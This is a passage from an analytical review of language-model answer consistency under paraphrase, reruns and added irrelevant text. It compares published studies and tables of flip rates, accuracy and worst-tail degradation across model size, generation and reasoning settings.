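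They therefore checked worst-tail degradation by splitting the trials, using half to select the most degraded tenth of the questions and the other half to measure how far those questions had dropped. A drop that appeared in the first half only by chance would not be expected to recur in the second. This method put GPT-5.4's figure on MMLU-Pro at 29.0 points, compared with 26.2 from the bootstrap. The split-sample figure was higher in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, so the published figures are, if anything, too low.

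Counting a question as inconsistent when any of its wordings gets a different answer has a similar weakness, and few studies correct for it. If each answer had an independent 2% chance of a random slip, a question with nine wordings would show a conflict about 17% of the time. Hua and colleagues found that 27% of questions switched between right and wrong under at least one of twelve instructions, and some of those switches could be random slips. They used temperature 0 to prevent such slips, but that doesn't always work.

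### What the controls leave

Maiti and Chowdhury ran the original instructions three times, so their data can be used to compare rewording with rerunning. For the reruns, they report the share of items that received the same category all three times, while their paraphrase figures compare pairs of replies. The two can be put on the same scale by assuming that each item whose category changed across the reruns received one category twice and another once. Two of the three pairs of runs then disagree on that item, so the average disagreement between two runs is two thirds of the share of items that changed.

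| Model | Different category on a rerun (estimate) | Different category on a paraphrase (lowest to highest of three) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5% | 4.6% to 5.9% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 1.9% | 4.0% to 9.9% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 2.8% | 4.6% to 9.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.2% | 7.2% to 9.2% |
| LFM2-8B | 3.5% | 6.3% to 7.1% |
| Falcon3-7B | 4.1% | 4.3% to 4.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8.1% | 6.1% to 17.3% |

For most of these models, paraphrases changed the category two to five times as often as reruns did. The exception is Falcon3, where rerunning explains nearly all of the changes. Llama-3-8B clearly exceeded its noise floor on only one paraphrase. An eighth model, Olmo-3-7B, often gave no usable category even with the original instructions, so its results are weak evidence about the effect of wording. These counts include changes between two wrong categories, and the researchers ran the models at a temperature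 of 0.2, which leaves a little randomness.

Rewording also changed answers more than rerunning the same prompt did in a study of shopping advice, where there is no single right answer. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) compared the brands named in about 6,000 replies to paraphrased prompts and about 6,000 replies to repeated prompts, all from OpenAI and Anthropic models. The overlap between pairs of replies, measured by the Jaccard index, averaged 0.288 for cosmetic changes, such as "best CRM" and "top CRM" (software for managing customer relations), which was lower than for reruns. It fell to 0.135 when the new wording added a requirement, such as "for a SaaS startup". An added requirement can reasonably change the list, so only the cosmetic changes are good evidence of inconsistency.

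Zhang and colleagues' experiment comes closest to excluding all the sources of false flips at once. The question never changes, a language model grades the answers, and repeated trials with a bootstrap account for chance. On MMLU-Pro, the noise floor made up between 18% and 48% of the observed instability across the eight models, so more than half remained for every model. The observed instability was above the floor even at the lower end of each model's 95% interval. However, this instability came from adding irrelevant text, not from rewording the question.

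## Whether consistency adds information to accuracy

A model that is rarely wrong can rarely flip, so a low flip rate may add no information beyond the model's accuracy score. Testing this requires comparing models of equal accuracy to see whether their flip rates differ by more than chance, and whether the difference would change anyone's choice of model.

Few studies directly test whether consistency adds information to accuracy. Omar and colleagues argue that stability is separate from accuracy, but they didn't mark answers as right or wrong, so they can't test the claim. Other researchers have correlated accuracy with consistency, but those correlations are easy to misread.

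### Correlations with opposite signs

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on about 53,000 four-option multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each question, and the options stayed in the same order. A model counted as consistent on a question if it chose the same option for all six wordings. The average model was consistent on roughly 70 to 85% of questions.

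The researchers then plotted accuracy against consistency, with one point for each model on each benchmark. The correlation was −0.51 among models with up to 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and +0.79 among larger models.

Read literally, the negative figure means that small models become less consistent as they improve. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that very simple models repeat one answer whatever the wording, but say this doesn't explain why the models that change their answers least are also wrong most often. The accuracy scores they report point to an explanation. Four weak models from three developers have identical scores, to the nearest point, on all six benchmarks: 22%, 25%, 23%, 27%, 22% and 25%. Two more models differ from these by one point on one benchmark.

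Random guessing would not produce this pattern. On RACE, a reading test that supplied 11,949 of the questions, a guesser would almost always score within one percentage point of 25%, yet five of these six models scored 22%. Models that always pick the first option would all score exactly the share of questions whose right answer comes first. They would also be perfectly consistent, because rewording a question doesn't change the order of its options.

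These six models, about a quarter of the smaller group, would add a cluster of points at high consistency and very low accuracy, which would tilt the fitted line downwards. Without them the correlation might be much weaker, or even positive. Faulty paraphrases could have the same effect, since a paraphrase that changes the question should change a competent model's answer but can't affect a model that ignores the question.

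The positive correlation of 0.79 doesn't show that consistency adds information to accuracy either. The larger models all averaged between 72% and 87% accuracy, and in that range the maximum flip rate derived earlier, 2A(1 − A), falls as accuracy rises. Some positive correlation would therefore appear even if every model flipped at the same fraction of its maximum. Differences between benchmarks also contribute. The larger models scored 63 to 74% on RACE and 88 to 95% on SciQ, a set of science questions, and models in general were less consistent on RACE. Accuracy accounts for about 62% of the variance in consistency among these points (0.79² ≈ 0.62), and the other 38% includes chance variation as well as any other factors.

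Averaging accuracy over the paraphrases would add little information about which model to prefer. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did worse on the paraphrases than on the original questions, but the ranking of models hardly changed. Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair, was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so at least 95% of pairs of models kept their order (ignoring ties). Any new information from rewording would have to come from results on individual questions.

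### Models that are consistently wrong

An older, often repeated idea is that accuracy and consistency are unrelated. Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022) reported in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* that the two "do not correlate". They used 3,962 paraphrases of TruthfulQA questions and counted two free-text answers as consistent if they meant the same thing, even if the wording differed.

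Their correlations come from the outputs of a single model, OPT-2.7B, so they bear on whether an answer the model repeats is more likely to be right, and don't compare accurate models with inaccurate ones. In the 1,000-question example, someone who asked each question twice would learn a good deal about whether to trust the answer. The model repeated its answer on 800 questions and was right on 720 of them, or 90%. On the 200 questions where its answers differed, the first answer was right only 80 times, or 40%.

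For OPT-2.7B, consistency would have been a useless or slightly misleading guide to accuracy. The correlations between its accuracy and the more meaningful consistency scores, including human judgements, ranged from −0.25 to −0.09. OPT-2.7B answered most of the questions wrongly. When a model is usually wrong, its answers vary on the questions it sometimes gets right, and its most consistent answers tend to be false.

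The five models in the study show no single relationship between consistency and truthfulness. The most consistent of the four OPT models was the least truthful, but GPT-3 was more consistent and more truthful than any of them.

Low accuracy can make a model look stable under other measures too. When Zhang and colleagues put meaningless text in front of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4.1's instability was only 1.0 point. But the model got only 3.8% of the questions right without the text, so it had very few right answers to lose.

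### Models of equal accuracy

The same experiment is the best available test because it includes several models with nearly equal accuracy. Instability is again the average size of the change per question, and worst-tail degradation is the average loss on the worst-hit tenth of questions. The last column gives the split-sample version of that loss. All figures except accuracy are in percentage points.

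| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy without added text | Instability | Worst-tail degradation | Worst-tail degradation, separate trials (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | 2.4 | 10.0 | 12.0 (5.8 to 18.4) |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | 4.6 | 26.2 | 29.0 (19.9 to 38.1) |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | 5.9 | 17.6 | 20.6 (12.1 to 29.5) |
| GPQA | GPT-5.5 | 63.8% | 4.9 | 12.2 | 15.6 (6.9 to 24.4) |
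| GPQA | gpt-oss-120b | 63.4% | 1.2 | 8.5 | 10.1 (1.7 to 20.9) |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | 6.2 | 21.7 | 26.0 (16.7 to 35.4) |
| SimpleQA | GPT-5.4 | 31.0% | 2.3 | 7.4 | 10.7 (5.5 to 16.6) |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 | 30.4% | 3.1 | 11.8 | 15.5 (9.8 to 21.0) |
| SimpleQA | Mistral Large 3 | 28.7% | 9.6 | 51.6 | 58.0 (41.1 to 71.4) |

On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.4 was about twice as unstable as GPT-5.5, although it was slightly more accurate and so had slightly less room to flip. The published intervals imply a standard error of about 0.9 for the 2.2-point gap in instability and about 5 for the 16-point gap in worst-tail degradation, so chance is unlikely to explain either. GPT-5.4 and Gemini can't be told apart on these figures, because their instability differs by only 1.3 points, with a standard error of about 1.1. Gemini also used a little reasoning and the GPT models used none, so the cleanest comparison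 is between the two GPT models.

That comparison is less clear on GPQA, where the sample had only 190 questions and the intervals overlap widely. The most striking contrast is on SimpleQA, where Mistral Large 3 was four times as unstable as GPT-5.4 at nearly the same accuracy, and the intervals for their worst-tail degradation are far apart.

On the 50 SimpleQA questions with the largest losses, Mistral lost about 26 right answers and GPT-5.4 about 4, while their overall accuracy changed by only −1.8 and +0.4 points. That difference is large for anyone who has checked which questions a model can answer and plans to rely on it for those. The difference is smaller on MMLU-Pro, where GPT-5.4 lost about 13 right answers on its worst 50 questions and GPT-5.5 about 5. That difference of eight in 500 would still outweigh GPT-5.4's one-point lead in accuracy without the added text, but average accuracy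 with the text added also puts GPT-5.5 ahead, by 80.5% to 79.1%.

### How much of the permitted flipping models do

To compare models that differ in accuracy, one can divide each model's flip rate by the maximum that its accuracy allows. The result is the share of the variance in correctness that comes from wording. The next table shows this share for one part of ParaNLU, the paraphrased two-answer problems of Srikanth and colleagues. Always giving the same answer scores about 50% on this part.

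| Model | Accuracy on paraphrases | Consistency | Flip rate | Maximum flip rate | Fraction of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-counting classifier | 52.6% | 80.9% | 19.1% | 49.9% | 38% |
| BiLSTM (an older neural network) | 60.4% | 74.2% | 25.8% | 47.8% | 54% |
| RoBERTa | 84.6% | 90.1% | 9.9% | 26.1% | 38% |
| RoBERTa, trained on three datasets | 81.5% | 88.6% | 11.4% | 30.2% | 38% |
| DeBERTa | 80.5% | 84.1% | 15.9% | 31.4% | 51% |
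| GPT-3 Curie | 51.3% | 88.0% | 12.0% | 50.0% | 24% |

RoBERTa flipped half as often as the word-counting classifier, but both reached 38% of their maximum flip rate, so RoBERTa's advantage in consistency is about what its accuracy would predict. DeBERTa flipped on 15.9% of pairs and the RoBERTa model trained on three datasets on 11.4%, although their accuracies are only a point apart. I would not draw a strong conclusion from that 4.5-point gap.

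The researchers picked the 250 problems evenly across RoBERTa's confidence levels and then reweighted the results to match an ordinary test set, so a few dozen problems probably account for most of the total weight.

DeBERTa's results show how accuracy measured on a single wording of each input can be misleading. DeBERTa was 3 to 7 points more accurate than RoBERTa on the ordinary test sets for all four parts of ParaNLU, but on the paraphrases it was less accurate and less consistent than RoBERTa in three of the four.

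The fraction also doesn't distinguish consistently right answers from consistently wrong ones. GPT-3 Curie has the lowest fraction in the table, but its accuracy is close to 50%, so it was consistently wrong about as often as it was consistently right. In another part of ParaNLU, where the task is to choose the likelier of two explanations, the BiLSTM never flipped and was about 52% accurate, like the word-counting classifier described earlier.

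Training can move accuracy and consistency together or apart. Srikanth and colleagues compared versions of RoBERTa pretrained on between 1 million and about 30 billion tokens of general text. Both accuracy and consistency rose with the amount of text. Up to 100 million tokens, the fraction of the maximum fell, which means consistency rose faster than accuracy alone would explain. After that, the fraction stayed about level, and consistency rose roughly as much as the gains in accuracy would explain.

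Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, had the opposite effect on consistency. Models that had seen 5% or less of the examples gave every problem the same answer, so they were highly consistent but only about 50% accurate. As they saw more examples, their accuracy rose and their consistency fell. A developer who tracked only the flip rate would have concluded that training was making the model worse.

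### The widest gap at middling accuracy

The gap between any-variant and all-variants accuracy also depends on how accurate a model is. These are some of the results that Faghih and colleagues report for TruthfulQA:

| Model | Original accuracy | All-variants accuracy | Any-variant accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 16.9% | 7.0% | 37.4% | 30.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 35.7% | 16.9% | 63.0% | 46.1 |
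| GPT-3.5 | 52.3% | 29.8% | 69.0% | 39.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 62.6% | 41.2% | 74.3% | 33.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 58.5% | 85.7% | 27.2 |
| Qwen3 14B, with reasoning | 76.1% | 64.8% | 78.8% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 81.8% | 69.8% | 87.6% | 17.8 |

The gap is widest for models of middling accuracy, as expected from the arithmetic of flips. If θ is again the share of a question's wordings that a model answers correctly, the chance that k randomly chosen wordings give a mixture of right and wrong answers is 1 − θᵏ − (1 − θ)ᵏ, which is largest at θ = 0.5. For a whole benchmark with accuracy A, the expected gap is at most 1 − Aᵏ − (1 − A)ᵏ, which equals 2A(1 − A) for two wordings.

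The same arithmetic explains why the trend reverses between benchmarks. On SimpleQA, where no model reached 40% accuracy, the gap grew with accuracy, from 1.4 points for Qwen2.5 7B (0.4% accurate) to 24.2 for GPT-4.1 (38.3%). On GSM8K, where every model was above 60%, it shrank as accuracy rose, from 41.0 points for Qwen3 0.6B (62.7%) to 9.3 for GPT-4.1 (94.0%). The paper gives two conflicting sets of GSM8K figures, but the gap shrinks in both. Better models could therefore appear less consistent in a study limited to hard questions and more consistent in one limited to easy questions.

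Accuracy alone doesn't determine the size of the gap. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 14B with reasoning had almost the same accuracy on TruthfulQA, but GPT-4.1's gap was twice as wide. Sampling error alone would very rarely produce a difference that large. However, the two models' results cover different sets of questions, with 405 of the 511 sampled questions for GPT-4.1 and 293 for Qwen3. If the questions missing from Qwen3's results were mostly unstable ones, Qwen3 would look more consistent than it is.

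The difference between the two models also depends on the measure. The majority answer and the original answer differed in correctness on 7.7% of questions for GPT-4.1 and 7.8% for Qwen3. GPT-4.1 seems to have had more isolated failures, which a majority vote hides.

### Reading a flip rate beside accuracy

A flip rate adds information, but only if the reader also knows the accuracy. One way to read them together is to calculate the maximum flip rate and the shares of questions that a model gets right both times and wrong both times. If A is the accuracy averaged over the two wordings and F is the flip rate, these shares are A − F/2 and 1 − A − F/2. The next table compares the model from the 1,000-question example with three imaginary ones.

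| Model | Accuracy | Flip rate | Maximum | Fraction of maximum | Right both times | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 79.5% | 15% | 32.6% | 46% | 72% | 13% |
| Equally accurate, steadier | 79.5% | 6% | 32.6% | 18% | 76.5% | 17.5% |
| More accurate | 95% | 6% | 9.5% | 63% | 92% | 2% |
| Same answer to every yes-or-no question | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The steadier model would suit a company that tests its chatbot once and then relies on the answers that passed, because it gets 765 questions right both times, compared with 720 for the other model. It also gets 175 wrong both times, compared with 130, so rewording a question after a wrong answer would help less often.

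The 95% accurate model has the same 6% flip rate as the steadier one, but three in five of its wrong answers are on questions that it gets right in the other wording. For the steadier model, the figure is about one in seven, because it mostly fails on questions that it can't answer in either wording. The developers of the 95% accurate model could remove most of its errors by getting it to answer both wordings correctly whenever it can answer one. The model that never flips is the least accurate of the four, and its flip rate alone wouldn't show this.

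## Whether larger models, newer models and longer reasoning reduce flips

A new model that flips less than an old one usually differs from it in several ways. It may have more parameters, belong to a later generation, write out more reasoning before it answers, and have been trained differently. To separate these causes, researchers need to compare models that differ in only one of them, such as different sizes in one developer's series, or a single model with its reasoning switched on and off. All four also affect accuracy, so flips may fall no more than the gain in accuracy would predict.

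### Parameter count

Early studies found a modest benefit from size. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency of Language Models* (Hagström et al., 2023) found that doubling a model's size made it about 1% to 3% more consistent. At that rate, a model 50 times as large would be roughly 6% to 18% more consistent. Raj and colleagues (2022) found that GPT-3 was more consistent than any of four OPT models, but the two families also differ in training, so size may not be the reason.

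Comparing Qwen3 models comes closer to isolating the effect of size, because they share a developer and a generation. Faghih and colleagues tested six of them, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. The next table gives their mismatch rates with reasoning switched off. The mismatch rate is again the share of questions where the result from the original wording differs from the majority result across wordings.

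| Parameters | GSM8K | MATH-500 | TruthfulQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 17.7% | 23.3% | 21.9% | 9.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 11.4% | 11.9% | 23.1% | 21.8% |
| 4 billion | 5.7% | 7.3% | 19.0% | 20.3% |
| 8 billion | 4.8% | 8.4% | 15.7% | 16.3% |
| 14 billion | 3.3% | 5.6% | 11.7% | 16.3% |
| 32 billion | 4.1% | 6.2% | 13.7% | 15.0% |

On the two maths benchmarks, the rate falls steeply up to about 4 billion parameters and slowly after that. The 32-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the 14-billion one on three benchmarks, but on GSM8K the gap is only eight questions out of 970, which could easily be chance. Faulty paraphrases don't explain the trend, because with the stricter paraphrase filter described earlier, the smallest model's GSM8K rate is still 18.8%, while these two models' rates are almost equal (2.8% and 2.9%).

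Much of the trend follows from accuracy. If a model's accuracy is A, two randomly chosen wordings of a GSM8K question can get one right and one wrong answer at most 2A(1 − A) of the time. The next table compares the measured rate with this maximum. The published disagreement rates are rounded to whole percentages, so the fractions in the last column could be off by about three points.

| Parameters | Average accuracy over all wordings | Two wordings get different marks | Maximum | Fraction of maximum |
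|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 58.3% | 23% | 48.6% | 47% |
| 1.7 billion | 77.4% | 16% | 35.0% | 46% |
| 4 billion | 85.6% | 12% | 24.7% | 49% |
| 8 billion | 87.0% | 11% | 22.6% | 49% |
| 14 billion | 89.0% | 9% | 19.6% | 46% |
| 32 billion | 88.9% | 9% | 19.7% | 46% |

On GSM8K, the largest model flips less than half as often as the smallest, but wording accounts for nearly the same share of the variation in both models' marks. Someone who knew only how accurate each model was could therefore have predicted the improvement in consistency. Faulty paraphrases may hide a further gain, since they cause a larger share of the flips in strong models. On MATH-500, the share of variation due to wording does fall, from between 26% and 31% for the three smallest models to between 14% and 23% for the three largest, but each figure is based on fewer than 150 questions.

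On TruthfulQA, the mismatch rate fell for a different reason, which is that switching between a wrong answer and "I don't know" dropped from about 12% of questions to under 3%. Flips between right and wrong did not decrease. The published rates imply that they occurred on 9.6% of questions for the smallest model and 11.1% for the largest. The largest model was also right on 65% of questions, compared with 20% for the smallest, so its maximum possible flip rate was higher (45%, against 32%). Keeping flips roughly level while that maximum rose is an improvement of a kind, but a user of the largest model would still see about one question in nine change between right and wrong.

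The smallest model has the lowest mismatch rate on SimpleQA, an apparent reversal of the trend, because it declined to answer 90% of the questions in their original wording. It got the rest wrong, so all its mismatches are switches between a wrong answer and a refusal. Flips between right and wrong rose with size on SimpleQA, from zero to between 2% and 3% for the three largest models, because those models had some right answers that could change to wrong ones.

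### Reports that smaller models are steadier

In contrast, *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) reports that model scale does not predict robustness and that larger models are more fragile. The study tested seven models on 19 science and maths problems, each in eight versions: the original, a paraphrase, one with the facts reordered, a longer one, a shorter one, one framed as an exam question, one framed as a business task, and one with a contrasting scenario added.

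They used a separate program to turn each solution into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, then scored the solution by how similar its list was to that of a reference solution. They did not count changed answers. If a model solved a problem twice in nearly the same words but answered 12 metres the first time and 21 metres the second, the two solutions would get almost the same score even though the answer flipped. A correct solution by an unusual method could also score much lower than a correct one by the usual method. The results therefore show how much the text of solutions varies, which may have little to do with flips.

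Even on these measures, the evidence that model size has an effect is mixed. The next table shows the three model families tested in two sizes. Steadier answers give a lower value on the first measure and higher values on the other two.

| Model | Average change in score | Versions with a change under 0.05 | Similarity of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4, 70 billion | 0.086 | 50.7% | 0.832 |
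| Hermes 4, 405 billion | 0.109 | 67.1% | 0.878 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 0.049 | 79.6% | 0.914 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 0.072 | 69.7% | 0.891 |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion | 0.211 | 27.0% | 0.527 |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion | 0.143 | 64.5% | 0.772 |

The smaller model is steadier on all three measures only in the Qwen3 pair. In the gpt-oss pair, the larger model is steadier on all three, although de Zarzà and colleagues cite that pair in support of their claim. In the Hermes pair, neither model is steadier on all three. The paper does not list any of these three within-family differences as statistically significant.

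The percentages in the middle column match counts out of 152, which is 19 problems times eight versions, so they seem to include the unchanged version. They also include the contrasting scenario, which, according to the paper, changes the meaning. Each version was run only once, at a temperature of 0.7, so part of every difference is run-to-run variation.

There is better evidence that small models can be more consistent when they repeat a task. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 agent models five times on each task and found that smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency, while robustness generally improved with size. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more from run to run.

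Low accuracy could produce the same pattern, because a small model that fails the same hard tasks every time will look very consistent. The outcome measure described earlier, the average of (2p − 1)², can't be lower than (2A − 1)² for an agent with overall success rate A. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time therefore scores at least 0.64 however erratic it is, while one that succeeds half the time can score zero.

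### Model generation

Mikaelson and colleagues published the most recent test across generations in November 2026. They tested fifteen OpenAI models from five generations, GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, in up to three sizes (nano, mini and full). Each model chose between the token gamble described earlier, an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens, with each amount offered 50 times. The result is the sure amount at which the model was indifferent between taking it and gambling.

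They then changed how they asked. They varied the reply format, the order of the two options, whether the sure amounts came together or in separate conversations, and whether the model explained its thinking first. The measures are spreads in tokens, so a lower figure means a steadier model. (The paper calls these measures "stability", which leads to sentences saying that stability "decreases" when the models are becoming steadier.)

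Results generally varied less from one generation to the next, both across reruns and across these changes. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 mini were exceptions in some cases, and Mikaelson and colleagues have no explanation for the GPT-5.4 results. Within each generation, the larger versions varied less, which agrees with the results on size.

They also tested four frontier models from different companies, adding 37 rewritten prompts and 31 prompts with an extra sentence. The first row of the next table gives the standard deviation over reruns, and the other rows give the largest difference between conditions. For the rewritten prompts and extra sentences, that difference covers only the steadiest 80% of variants.

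| What changed | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (rerun) | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.312 |
| Rewritten prompt | 0.004 | 0 | 0 | 0.860 |
| Extra sentence | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.907 |
| Option order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.950 |
| Together or separate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.459 |
| Reply format | 0 | 0.185 | 0.022 | 0.431 |

Claude Opus 5 is the least stable of the four models in every row. The paper describes it as "substantially more stable than the other models", but this must be a mistake, because the next sentence cites 0.312 as the highest figure. No rewording had much effect on three of the four models, so this kind of inconsistency has almost disappeared from some current models, but not all.

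It is less clear that the result extends to ordinary questions. A choice between gambles has no correct answer, so the study can't count right answers lost or gained. It does have an easy calculation, however. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, and a model that works this out and compares it with the sure amount will choose the same way whatever the wording. Full-size models moved towards exactly this behaviour. GPT-4.1 was indifferent at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. (With sure amounts in whole tokens, a model that gambles at 9 and takes the sure amount at 10 gets an estimate of about 9.5.)

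Mikaelson and colleagues think the models became more consistent because they started calculating. As evidence, they note that the early models came closer to the calculated answer when they saw all the options together or explained their thinking first, both of which make the calculation easier.

In realistic scenarios, how much answers shifted between wordings depended on the kind of bad outcome. Where a bad outcome triggered a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing, models were cautious in every wording instead of maximising the average, and their answers shifted by 0.01 to 0.06 on a normalised scale. Where a bad outcome only meant less of something, such as fewer trips, answers shifted by 0.15 to 0.24. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively suggest that a model is stable when the situation points to a single rule, whether or not that rule is to maximise the average. If so, newer models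 should be most consistent on questions with an obvious method and may improve much less on matters of judgement.

The trend is less regular on benchmark questions. Zhang and colleagues put meaningless text in front of questions and tested three successive OpenAI models with reasoning switched off. The table gives instability, which is the average size of the change in a question's accuracy, in percentage points. Accuracy without the added text is in brackets.

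| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 4.3 (78.0%) | 4.6 (81.2%) | 2.4 (80.2%) |
| GPQA | 5.6 (57.3%) | 6.2 (63.1%) | 4.9 (63.8%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1.0 (3.8%) | 3.1 (11.5%) | 1.4 (12.9%) |
| SimpleQA | 3.1 (30.4%) | 2.3 (31.0%) | 2.4 (50.0%) |

GPT-5.4 was no steadier than GPT-4.1 overall. The small differences on MMLU-Pro and GPQA may be chance, and GPT-4.1 had few right answers to lose on Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5.5 does look steadier. On Humanity's Last Exam it was about as accurate as GPT-5.4 but less than half as unstable, and it lost 4.3 points on its worst tenth of questions, compared with 18.8 for GPT-5.4. On SimpleQA the two were equally unstable, but GPT-5.5 answered half the questions correctly, while GPT-5.4 answered under a third. A newer model can therefore be steadier than its accuracy would suggest, but one release in this short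 series brought no visible gain. The comparison doesn't control for size or training, so it can't show what made GPT-5.5 different.

Reliability has improved even less for agents. The 15 models that Rabanser and colleagues tested span early 2024 to mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but the overall reliability score rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, a customer service simulation, and barely on GAIA, a set of tasks for a general assistant that can browse the web and handle files. Even the newest models did not reliably repeat their successes and failures across five runs of the same task. Performance on reworded instructions improved modestly.

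As noted earlier, the study's measure for reworded instructions misses flips that cancel out. The researchers also set the temperature to zero wherever they could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting and ran at the provider's default. Some of the newer models may therefore have run with more randomness than the older ones, which would make progress in repeatability look smaller than it was.

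### Reasoning before the answer

In theory, longer reasoning could either increase or reduce flips. A long answer gives small rounding differences more chances to grow, and one wrong step can make everything after it wrong. But a model that writes out its working can also correct a mistake or reach the same result by a different route.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1, which has no separate reasoning mode. Their usual prompt asked for an answer "along with a brief explanation", and the alternative told the model to think step by step (chain-of-thought prompting). The next table shows the effect. Worst-tail degradation is again the average loss on the worst-hit tenth of questions.

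| Benchmark | Accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 78.0% → 81.2% | 4.3 → 1.3 | 19.7 → 6.4 | 304 → 503 |
| GPQA | 57.3% → 64.1% | 5.6 → 2.3 | 22.7 → 3.7 | 589 → 884 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.8% → 4.6% | 1.0 → 0.8 | 5.4 → 4.8 | 1,178 → 1,473 |
| SimpleQA | 30.4% → 32.2% | 3.1 → 1.7 | 11.8 → 7.6 | 111 → 207 |

Higher accuracy can't account for these reductions. On MMLU-Pro, the gain in accuracy lowered the maximum possible flip rate by only about a tenth, from 34% to 31%, while instability fell by more than two thirds. On SimpleQA, the maximum rose slightly because accuracy moved closer to 50%, but instability still fell by almost half. This is some of the best evidence that consistency can improve separately from accuracy, because the model and questions stayed the same and only the instruction changed.

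Reasoning helped proportionally less on SimpleQA than on MMLU-Pro or GPQA. Zhang and colleagues suggest that factual errors may be harder to correct by reasoning. This is plausible, since a person who misremembers which football team came second in a group can't correct the mistake by reasoning more carefully.

A little reasoning seems to bring most of the benefit. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, moving from no reasoning to the lowest setting added about 130 reasoning tokens, raised accuracy from 81.2% to 87.9%, and sharply reduced both instability and worst-tail degradation. Most of the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 disappeared, so GPT-5.5's advantage on that benchmark applies mainly when neither model reasons. Going from the medium to the high setting did not reduce worst-tail degradation for either model. At the high setting, GPT-5.4 made hardly any of the calculation errors that had accounted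 for most of its losses, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

The added text could also change how long a model reasoned. At its highest setting, gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 2,041 reasoning tokens on the plain questions and 1,631 when meaningless text came first, a fifth fewer. Its average accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, so a user who tracked accuracy alone would not have noticed the change.

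Paraphrases give similar results on most benchmarks. Faghih and colleagues ran all six Qwen3 models with and without "thinking", a mode in which the model writes out long reasoning before it answers. Thinking lowered the mismatch rate at every size on GSM8K, MATH-500 and TruthfulQA. The largest effects were on MATH-500, where the rate for the 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 11.9% to 1.6%. The smallest was for the 14-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, from 3.3% to 3.1%. However, the results for the two modes don't always cover the same questions. On TruthfulQA, the results for the 32-billion-parameter model cover 388 questions without thinking and 275 with it.

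On GSM8K, the reduction in flips is again about the size expected from the rise in accuracy. The 0.6-billion-parameter model with thinking averaged 78.4% accuracy over all wordings, and two wordings of the same question got different marks 16% of the time. The 1.7-billion-parameter model without thinking averaged 77.4% and had the same 16% flip rate. Across the six models with thinking, the flip rate was 43% to 49% of its maximum, similar to the range without thinking.

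Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found a large extra benefit. Faulty paraphrases could explain part of the difference, because better reasoning can't remove the flips they cause. Zhang and colleagues never changed the question, so their experiment contains no such flips.

SimpleQA is the exception once more. Thinking raised the mismatch rate for four of the six models:

| Parameters | Questions declined, without thinking | Questions declined, with thinking | Mismatch, without thinking | Mismatch, with thinking |
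|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 90.3% | 38.2% | 9.1% | 28.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 62.4% | 21.1% | 21.8% | 13.7% |
| 4 billion | 48.5% | 26.6% | 20.3% | 18.8% |
| 8 billion | 49.0% | 57.8% | 16.3% | 20.2% |
| 14 billion | 24.8% | 60.0% | 16.3% | 19.2% |
| 32 billion | 28.0% | 46.1% | 15.0% | 20.5% |

None of these models got more than 5% of the questions right in either mode, so nearly all the mismatches are switches between a wrong answer and "I don't know". Such switches can be most frequent when a model declines about half the time. In five of the six rows (all but the 8-billion model), the mismatch rate rose when thinking moved the share of declined questions closer to half and fell when it moved the share further away. Thinking mostly changed how often these models guessed. For the 32-billion model, the share of questions that switched between right and wrong was about 2% in both modes.

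In agent tests by Rabanser and colleagues, reasoning models were also generally more reliable than other models, though their reliability improved less than their accuracy. The tests compared different models rather than the same model with and without reasoning, so they are weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning itself.

### Training stage

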